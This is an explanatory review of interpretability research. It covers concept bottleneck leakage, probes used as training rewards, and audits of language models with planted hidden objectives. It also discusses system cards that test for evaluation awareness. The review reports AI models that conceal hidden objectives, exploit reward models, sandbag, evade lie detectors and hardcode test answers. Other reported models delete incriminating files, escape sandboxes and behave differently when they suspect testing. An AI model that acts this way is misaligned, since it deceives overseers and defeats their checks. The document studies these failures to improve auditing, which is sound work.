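Some scores are much easier to inflate than others. In one test of language models' written explanations, researchers insert a word into a question. If the word changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input, which would reveal nothing about which words mattered. The paper calls a score α-gameable if a model can achieve the value α when its mentions of a word are statistically independent of the word's effect. The original test is 1-gameable, the worst possible result. A version that measures the correlation between mentions and effects is at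 most 0-gameable.

That proof covers only explanations unrelated to what affected the model's answer, so it doesn't rule out subtler ways of raising the correlation. The correlation also depends on which words the researchers insert. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60 per cent of the inserted words that change its answer and 20 per cent of those that don't. Siegel and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of 0.41 if half the inserted words change the answer, but 0.27 if one in eleven does.

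### A bottleneck made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model must first predict named concepts and then predict its answer from those alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the model as two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)). For a knee X-ray *x*, *g* gives a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs", and *f* uses the scores to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor can read the scores and correct any that are wrong, and *f* then updates the answer. These models were about as accurate as standard networks.

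There are three ways to train one:

- In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concepts, and *f* learns separately from their true values.
- In *sequential* training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces.
- In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising L_task + λL_concept, where the two terms are the errors on the answer and on the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter.

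Because *g* usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no, it can give *f* information that the named concepts don't contain. Researchers call this weakness leakage. Suppose two bird species both have red wings and match on every other named concept, so the concepts alone can't distinguish them. *g* could still give one species a score of 0.91 for "red wing" and the other 0.97. Both scores count as yes, so every concept prediction is correct, but *f* can identify the species by checking whether the score is above 0.94.

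Joint training strongly rewards this kind of leak. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, lowering a score from 0.97 to 0.91 for one species adds about 0.06 to the concept error for those birds, or 0.03 on average if half the birds belong to that species. Guessing between two equally common species gives a task error of 0.69, and the leak removes nearly all of that. The leak therefore reduces the total error unless λ is above about 20, and a smaller gap between the scores would add even less concept error. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that a reader can then no longer interpret the score as the probability that the concept is present.

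### Finding the leak

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from X-rays using only one concept at a time, with the concept and the grade learned jointly. If the bottleneck worked, these models should do no better than predictors given the concept's true value. Across ten concepts, the predictors given true values had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, while the joint models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower, so the output labelled as a single concept was carrying most of the information used to predict the grade.

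Models trained in the other two ways performed much more like the predictors with true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only kind to provide the design's intended benefits. They also found that heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in an independently trained model. That evidence is weaker because one of their main methods was integrated gradients, which gave mixed results on networks with random weights.

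Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training also leaks information. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and *f* should have been right 50 per cent of the time. It was right 69 per cent of the time. The first stage never saw the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. But its scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance is correlated with which digit the image shows.

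Meaningless concepts leaked too. When Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random boundaries in the space of images, the scores still captured much of the structure of the data, and leakage increased with the number of concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for bottlenecks in which *f* receives every concept at once. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in a *d*-dimensional description of the images, a number of random concepts proportional to *d* will very probably keep them separable. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a long list of concepts means anything. Large dictionaries of random directions did well on probing tests for much the same reason.

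### Tests for leakage

One test for leakage compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines any accuracy above that limit as leakage. Investigators can also replace the model's concept scores with the correct values. If accuracy then falls, *f* must have been relying on information in the scores other than the concepts themselves.

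Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, consider such a fall in ordinary bottleneck models to be sure proof of leakage, but they warn that its absence proves little. They propose measuring the leaked information directly. For concept *i*, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

where *ĉᵢ* is the predicted score, *cᵢ* is the concept's true value and *y* is the answer. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. A companion score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

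Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple shapes, both of which predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model matched the accuracy its final stage could have reached if trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Their leakage score distinguished the two models, and across eight datasets its correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older score wrongly indicated leakage in models whose final stage had been trained only on true yes-or-no concepts and so had never learned to use any extra information.

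Even the better scores can reward the wrong model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which looks far cleaner. But the energy-based model scores well because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A designer who picked the model with the least leakage would have chosen one whose concepts don't explain its answers. (The figures come from a single training run of each model.)

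### Repairs and what they cost

Several natural fixes for leakage fail. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to carry whatever the named concepts omitted, but it didn't reliably do so, and the named units still leaked. Training the concept scores to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but many yes-or-no concepts together can still carry information beyond what they are named for. Parisini and colleagues found that increasing λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that values above about 10 could harm the model's performance or increase leakage again.

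A stricter method removes leakage in simple cases. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty whenever a unit's value differs from what its concept alone would predict. A model would then be penalized for giving one red-winged species 0.91 and another 0.97. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models trained under the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the percentage by which the model's internal values reduce uncertainty about relevant but unnamed factors.

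| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple images, the named concepts revealed little about the answer, so most of the original accuracy had come from information outside them. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since the concepts can support only the lower figure. That argument is fair for MPI3D and Shapes3D but less persuasive for CIFAR-10, where the model lost 3.3 points of accuracy and kept nearly all its leakage. With a weaker penalty, the bird model lost no accuracy,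 but its leakage fell only to 3.4 per cent.

*Concept Flow Models* proposes a different design, in which the model makes a series of smaller decisions, using a few concepts for each. With *m* decisions, keeping the classes separable would take about *m* times as many random concepts. This makes meaningless concepts less useful to the model, but meaningful ones may still leak information.

### Leaving the leak in

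Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. He trained models to identify 200 bird species from 22 concepts. A model with no leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while one that also had 500 unlabelled units was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the concepts about equally well.

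He considers leakage benign if the unnamed information stays separate from the part of the model that people change when they correct a concept. He encourages this separation by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes the model's errors on the task when every concept has its true value. With this term, correcting concepts improved the accurate model's answers.

Researchers commonly treat improvement after correction as a sign that a model uses its concepts properly, but training here directly rewarded accuracy after correction, so by Goodhart's law the improvement is weaker evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga also has evidence that training didn't target. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final stage. The leaky model's list shared 4.31 entries on average with the list from the model without leakage, compared with 4.45 between two training runs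 of the model without leakage. The leaky model therefore relies heavily on the same concepts. Still, hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can add up, and something outside the concepts must account for the leaky model's extra accuracy.

The new term covers only models with every concept corrected, but a busy doctor might correct just two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting every concept now reduced the average error slightly instead of increasing it. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model at some point did worse than it had with no corrections. They also proved that a correction can still do arbitrarily large harm when a model comes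 arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for benign leakage.

Adding a training penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced the 91.2 per cent to 51.4 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1 per cent compared with 78.2. The harm during correction was usually small, and the penalty reduced its average peak by more than 90 per cent. The penalty is therefore useful, but Verghese and colleagues note that it samples corrections at random, while people will choose which concepts to correct and may make combinations that training rarely covered.

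### Softmax linear units

Anthropic met a similar problem in language models, where nobody supplies a list of concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make single neurons easier to interpret by changing the function that each MLP layer applies to its values:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. When each value in a layer is multiplied by its share, a layer with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps about 3.8 of the 4. If the same total is split between two neurons, as in (2, 2, 0, 0), each keeps only about 0.9. The function therefore preserves features that sit on one neuron better than features spread across several.

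Evaluators looked at text that activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They quickly found a plausible interpretation for about 60 per cent of neurons in the new models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones. The new models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but only after Elhage and colleagues added a step that rescales the layer's output. That step can make small values large again, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can still reach later layers. The researchers found some evidence of this, and concluded that the new design might be making some features easier to see while hiding others more deeply.

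The percentages measure only what the neurons appear to show, so they could not have revealed the problem. The evaluation also relied on people seeing a pattern in a neuron's top examples, and annotators studying BERT saw patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons. The blinded comparison with ordinary models makes the increase more credible, but it doesn't show that the interpretations were complete.

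### Training on what an interpretability tool reports

Developers can also keep the network's design as it is and use a tool such as a probe to decide what to reward during training. Supporters of this approach, including Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argue that developers could correct a model more precisely if they could see what it was learning. At present, developers influence what a model learns mainly through their choice of data and rewards.

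In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers used probes to find factual claims that were probably false and rewarded the language model Gemma 3 12B for correcting them. They report that the resulting system was 58 per cent less likely to state falsehoods as fact and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

Critics reply that a tool used this way loses its value as an independent check. Training against a monitor can leave the unwanted behaviour in place and remove only the signal that revealed it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a probe raises no alarm for 90 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of deceptive ones. An honest model is then nine times as likely as a deceptive one to raise no alarm. If training makes deceptive models avoid alarms as often as honest ones, that ratio falls to 1, and an auditor can no longer use the absence of an alarm to distinguish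 between them.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help choose which answers training would reward. The models evaded the detector and deceived more than 85 per cent of the time under some conditions, but became mostly honest under others. A more accurate detector made honesty more likely. These results are evidence against both the claim that such training always fails and the claim that it is safe by default.

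The amount of training also matters. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded natural language autoencoders for making true claims, and this worked best in a short final phase of training.

The critics' objection is more serious when a developer has no other way to check what a probe measures. Anyone can check factual claims against outside sources, so Goodfire's result doesn't depend on the probes remaining accurate after training. But no outside source records a model's motives. If a developer trained on a probe for deceptive intent and had kept no other method in reserve, that probe might be the only evidence that the training had worked.

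## Audits of models with a planted hidden objective

Some researchers plant a hidden objective in a language model and test whether an investigator can find it. Because they know what the objective is, they can measure how often an auditing method fails. Audits of an ordinary model can't show this, however many of them find nothing, because no one knows whether there was a hidden objective to find. Karvonen and colleagues could score their activation oracle on secret words only because they knew which word each model had learned.

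A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour, a term borrowed from biology. The researchers know what they trained it to do, but usually not how it does it. To check claims about mechanisms, they instead build small networks with a known circuit.

### A blind audit at Anthropic

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. The planted objective was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These errors give high scores to features that don't make an answer better. The researchers trained a language model on documents about the errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general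 objective rather than a list of separate habits. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model for anything concerning. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get past the model's concealment, and searches of the training data.

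The result shows that interpretability can be part of a successful audit, but it's weaker evidence that the audit needed interpretability. The teams that could look inside the model could also search the documents that had taught it about reward models. To separate the effects of these two kinds of access, the study would have needed some teams with the weights but not the data, and others with the data but not the weights.

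Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such a game is also hard to repeat, because human auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues had already replaced human auditors with investigator agents, language models that use tools over many steps, and had them audit the same Anthropic model. AuditBench extends this approach to many more models.

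### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in particular situations: one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then made two versions of each model, using a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

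The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one further tool. Five of these tools used the model's activations:

- an SAE;
- an activation oracle;
- the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer favours;
- two forms of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

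All but one of the other tools changed how the agent prompted the model. The agent could have the model continue plain text with no chat format, write the user's next message, or continue a reply the agent had started. Each method also had an assisted version, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. The last tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated system that runs test conversations.

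At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right in 16 runs for each model and set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Answering from a set opening, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
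| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the best of the interpretability tools, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit overall, though the SAE made a large difference in some cases. For example, in one version of the model, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It did better still with the activation oracle (14 runs) and with two of the assisted prompting tools (15 runs each).

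Looking inside a model can sometimes add something to an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another auditing game in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only prompt the models could not identify which ones were doing so.

A run counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour. AuditBench's success rates therefore show how often an agent misses a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that Llama has quirks of its own, so an agent may correctly report a problem that nobody planted.

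### Tools that find evidence an agent can't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglect a useful tool that has the model continue plain text. In two-thirds of the runs where this tool was available, the agent never used it. The assisted version of the tool reliably exposed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents with the unassisted version found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs.

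Tools can also distract the auditing agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads. Agents given Petri transcripts sent the model about a third as many prompts of their own as agents that could only chat with it. They found the model that defers to users who are wrong more often (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but found the one that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 runs, compared with 60).

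An agent may read relevant evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model writes programs that pass a set of tests by storing the expected answers. The SAE showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the test without the agent already knew the behaviour, which makes a clue much easier to recognise. Researchers who publish a readable feature from a model they trained have the same advantage, so the feature's relevance will seem more obvious to them than it would to an auditor.

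Results with Haiku 4.5 as the investigator might be a poor guide to what a stronger investigator could do with these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that assistance may matter less as agents improve.

### Networks with a known circuit

An auditor who names the right behaviour can still be wrong about how the model produces it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know what every part of the network does and can check explanations of its mechanisms. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 such programs with their weights. But these weights don't come from training, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

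The 85 networks in *InterpBench* (2024) learned their weights through training that made them respond to interchange interventions in the same way as compiled networks. They have more attention heads than the compiled networks, which leaves some heads outside the circuit, so a method for finding the circuit can err by including too much as well as too little. Another network contains a simplified version of the circuit researchers proposed for GPT-2 Small on the names task.

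When a network's true circuit is known, researchers can check a proposed circuit connection by connection. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods this way on 16 such networks. Between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors were missed connections. An auditor who relied on such a circuit to rule out a dangerous pathway could therefore overlook one that exists.

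Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combine a planted circuit with tests on four ordinary language models, for which nobody has a correct circuit. For the ordinary models, they can only measure whether a circuit behaves like the full model. Let *m* be the strength of the preference for the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything removed. If the full model's preference is 4, the empty model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, then *f* is 0.75 and the circuit falls 0.25 short. MIB combines the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better.

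The measure for the planted circuit is the chance that a method scores a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it. Guessing would average 0.5. The table compares some of the results with those for the names task on two ordinary models. Most of these methods estimate the effect of patching each connection without patching it.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
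|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Simple estimate, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Refined estimate, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Refined estimate, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching found circuits for GPT-2 that reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but it did worse than random scores at identifying the planted circuit. The simple estimate identified the planted circuit better than one of the refined estimates did, although its circuits for the ordinary models matched the models' behaviour much less closely. These results could be peculiar to the one planted circuit tested, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. Still, the table gives no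 reason to assume that the circuit that best reproduces a model's behaviour is the true one.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested that assumption on InterpBench by comparing circuits of equal size from the same search method. With the ACDC method, the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 8.4 per cent of comparisons when the researchers replaced the removed activations with values from other inputs. When they used zeros instead, the figure was 51.9 per cent, about the same as chance.

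Scores on the ordinary models have since improved slightly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which new methods reached distances of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen on the names task. It gives no planted-circuit scores for these methods, so the reported improvement is in matching behaviour. Rankings also depend on which aspect of behaviour researchers measure. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a method called MAttr did better than a rival at finding circuits that favour the right answer, but much worse on distance from the full model, because its circuits tended to favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

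MIB also tests methods that look for a particular variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features were no better than single neurons. Every method did poorly on one variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Nobody planted that variable, and Mueller and colleagues allow that the models may not have it, so a low score could mean a bad method or a wrong hypothesis. High scores are ambiguous too. In the competition, adding non-linear steps to distributed alignment search raised its average accuracy on the variable for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. But Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown.

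### Whether the results transfer

The main objection to this work is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make the general point that simplified settings are valuable for controlled tests but their lessons may not carry over. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which could make planted behaviours unusually easy to find. But narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to read.

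Researchers can respond by planting the same behaviour in several ways and checking whether the results change. In AuditBench, the results changed a great deal. The table shows the average effect of the five interpretability tools on the agent's success rate, compared with chat alone.

| Planted by training on | Training against confession | Effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
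| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Researchers who tested only the models in the top row would have concluded that interpretability helps, while researchers who tested only those in the bottom row would have concluded that it gets in the way. Much of the best tool's lead also came from the way the behaviours had been planted. That tool, which has the model continue plain text, with assistance, gave success rates above 80 per cent on models trained on documents, which had learned about their behaviour from plain text. The improvement was modest for models trained on conversations and largely disappeared when they also had the stronger training against confession. For those models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

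The model in Anthropic's blind audit learned about reward models from documents. The successful audits may therefore be better evidence that audits work on other models trained this way than that they work on models in general.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tried to explain some of this variation by re-examining 19 models from the earlier study, in which various training methods had planted three harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

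They then planted medical biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such as a tendency to give Asian patients low doses. Training the model to prefer the biased answer over the original one preserved more of its medical ability than training it only to reproduce the biased answer. Averaging the result with the original weights preserved still more:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here *W₀* is the original model, *W₁* is the model with the planted bias, and *q* sets how much of the change to keep. In one model with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before.

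When an investigator agent audited 163 of these medical models, making a model more like the original did not consistently make its bias easier or harder to find. In a tool similar to the logit lens, models with a race bias showed more signs of it if they had kept more medical ability, while models with a gender bias showed fewer if they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the remaining abilities cause the difference.

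Another reply accepts that planted behaviours are unrealistic but argues that failures to find them are still informative. The models in *Pando* (2026) learned a decision rule, such as when to buy a car given certain facts about it, and an agent had to predict their decisions on new cases. *Pando* argues that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to manage a real audit. This is persuasive if planted rules are easier to find than natural ones, but Wang and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so damage from the original training may have caused some of its earlier failures.

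Wang and colleagues judge a planted model's realism by how closely it resembles the original model apart from the planted behaviour. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy, and that designers could optimise for it too hard. A close resemblance doesn't make the planted behaviour itself realistic. In each of these studies, the researchers chose the behaviour and used narrow training to add it to a finished model. A behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely through the network, and none of these studies measures how often an audit would find such a behaviour.

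## Interpretability in pre-release safety assessments

A company deciding whether to release a model has no planted objective to check an auditor's answer against. It usually publishes a summary of its evidence in a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes an audit of the model's internals, which the company believed was the first such audit of a leading language model before release.

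Sonnet 4.5 did very well on tests that tempted it to misbehave, but as training went on it remarked more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after making such a remark, so the good results might poorly predict how the model would treat real users. Anthropic could have discarded the runs that contained a remark, but that wouldn't help if the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

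### Suppressing the signs of a test

The investigators trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of the unfinished model. They used it to compare the finished model with an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, the ten features whose activity grew most included several for fake or fictional content. On one set of scenarios, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" grew more than any other. The investigators measured this feature's activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

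To find out whether these representations affected behaviour, the investigators suppressed them. They tried 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". For each direction *v*, they changed the activation *h* at every token to

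h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength, and ran the tests again.

| Test | Model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

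In one of the tempting scenarios, the model could use a gap in the logging to delete files that incriminated it. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in these scenarios. For most directions, this produced misaligned actions no more than 5 per cent of the time, and only the most effective reached 8 or 9 per cent. As a control, the investigators suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so a general disturbance of the model probably does not explain the results for SAE features.

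The control with random SAE features is less informative about the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the investigators gave every SAE feature the same length but didn't adjust these four directions to match. Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction might combine recognition of tests with something related to good conduct, though it considers this unlikely. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" also makes the word "fraud" more likely, so it might help the model notice wrongdoing as well as fake scenarios. One transcript counts against this explanation. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote that using certain data would violate company policy, but used the data anyway.

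An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that a model doesn't normally use. The investigators therefore checked whether four of the features predicted the behaviour of an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 without any intervention. Of 1,000 runs, they examined those in which the model never mentioned a test. The features distinguished misaligned runs from the others slightly better than chance, so recognising tests probably has some influence in normal operation, but it explains little of the variation in behaviour.

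The experiment is good evidence that recognising tests improved some of the model's results, but it doesn't provide a corrected score. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of a research programme at Google DeepMind, reads too much into the experiment when it describes it as replacing a suspicious misalignment score of 0 per cent with "a more believable 8%". That figure is roughly the strongest result from 14 directions, at a strength that the investigators had tuned to make effects visible, and choosing the largest of many results tends to exaggerate the effect. Eight cases in 100 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, and the 100 prompts closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training.

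Even with its most influential direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any suppression. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the tempting scenarios and over 40 per cent of the research sabotage tests. The suppression results therefore also don't show that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only for the tests. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement between the two models.

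### System cards in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, after another experiment of this kind. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as reporting modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic gave two interpretations. The model might be more willing to help real users do harm than its test results suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and the test results would be accurate. Comparing how active these representations are during tests and during real attempts at misuse would help decide between the two interpretations.

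For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, investigators used more kinds of tool. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of the methods in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, describes directions that represent emotions. Pushing the model towards positive emotions led to more destructive actions, and pushing it towards negative ones led to fewer. The investigators also translated activations into text. They knew that the translations might contain made-up content, but treated a concept that came up consistently at several positions as solid evidence. Repetition does strengthen the evidence, but the mentions are not independent, because one network wrote all the translations.

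The cards from June include claims about what models represent. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. But the model could have represented the actions as wrong without that representation affecting what it did or amounting to awareness in any stronger sense. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic distinguishes more carefully between what the model represents and how that affects its behaviour. Anthropic says the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects.

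Overall risk ratings depend on much more than interpretability. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It based the change on observed conduct, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

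Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both models suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and lists interpretability among its sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

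The same article describes a test in which Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The fall may reflect a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspects tests unusually often, and the percentages alone can't show how much of the fall is due to that. Investigators faced the same question with Sonnet 4.5.

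All these documents come from Anthropic, which has been unusually open about this work. Other developers may use interpretability differently.

### Finding a problem, explaining it and ruling it out

System cards use interpretability to support three kinds of claim, which need different amounts of evidence. The easiest to support is that a problem exists, because one good example is enough and investigators can often confirm it by other means. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAE features suggested that the model's ability to recognize tests might be distorting the results. After investigators suppressed this recognition, the model took misaligned actions, which anyone can read in the transcripts without trusting a feature's label.

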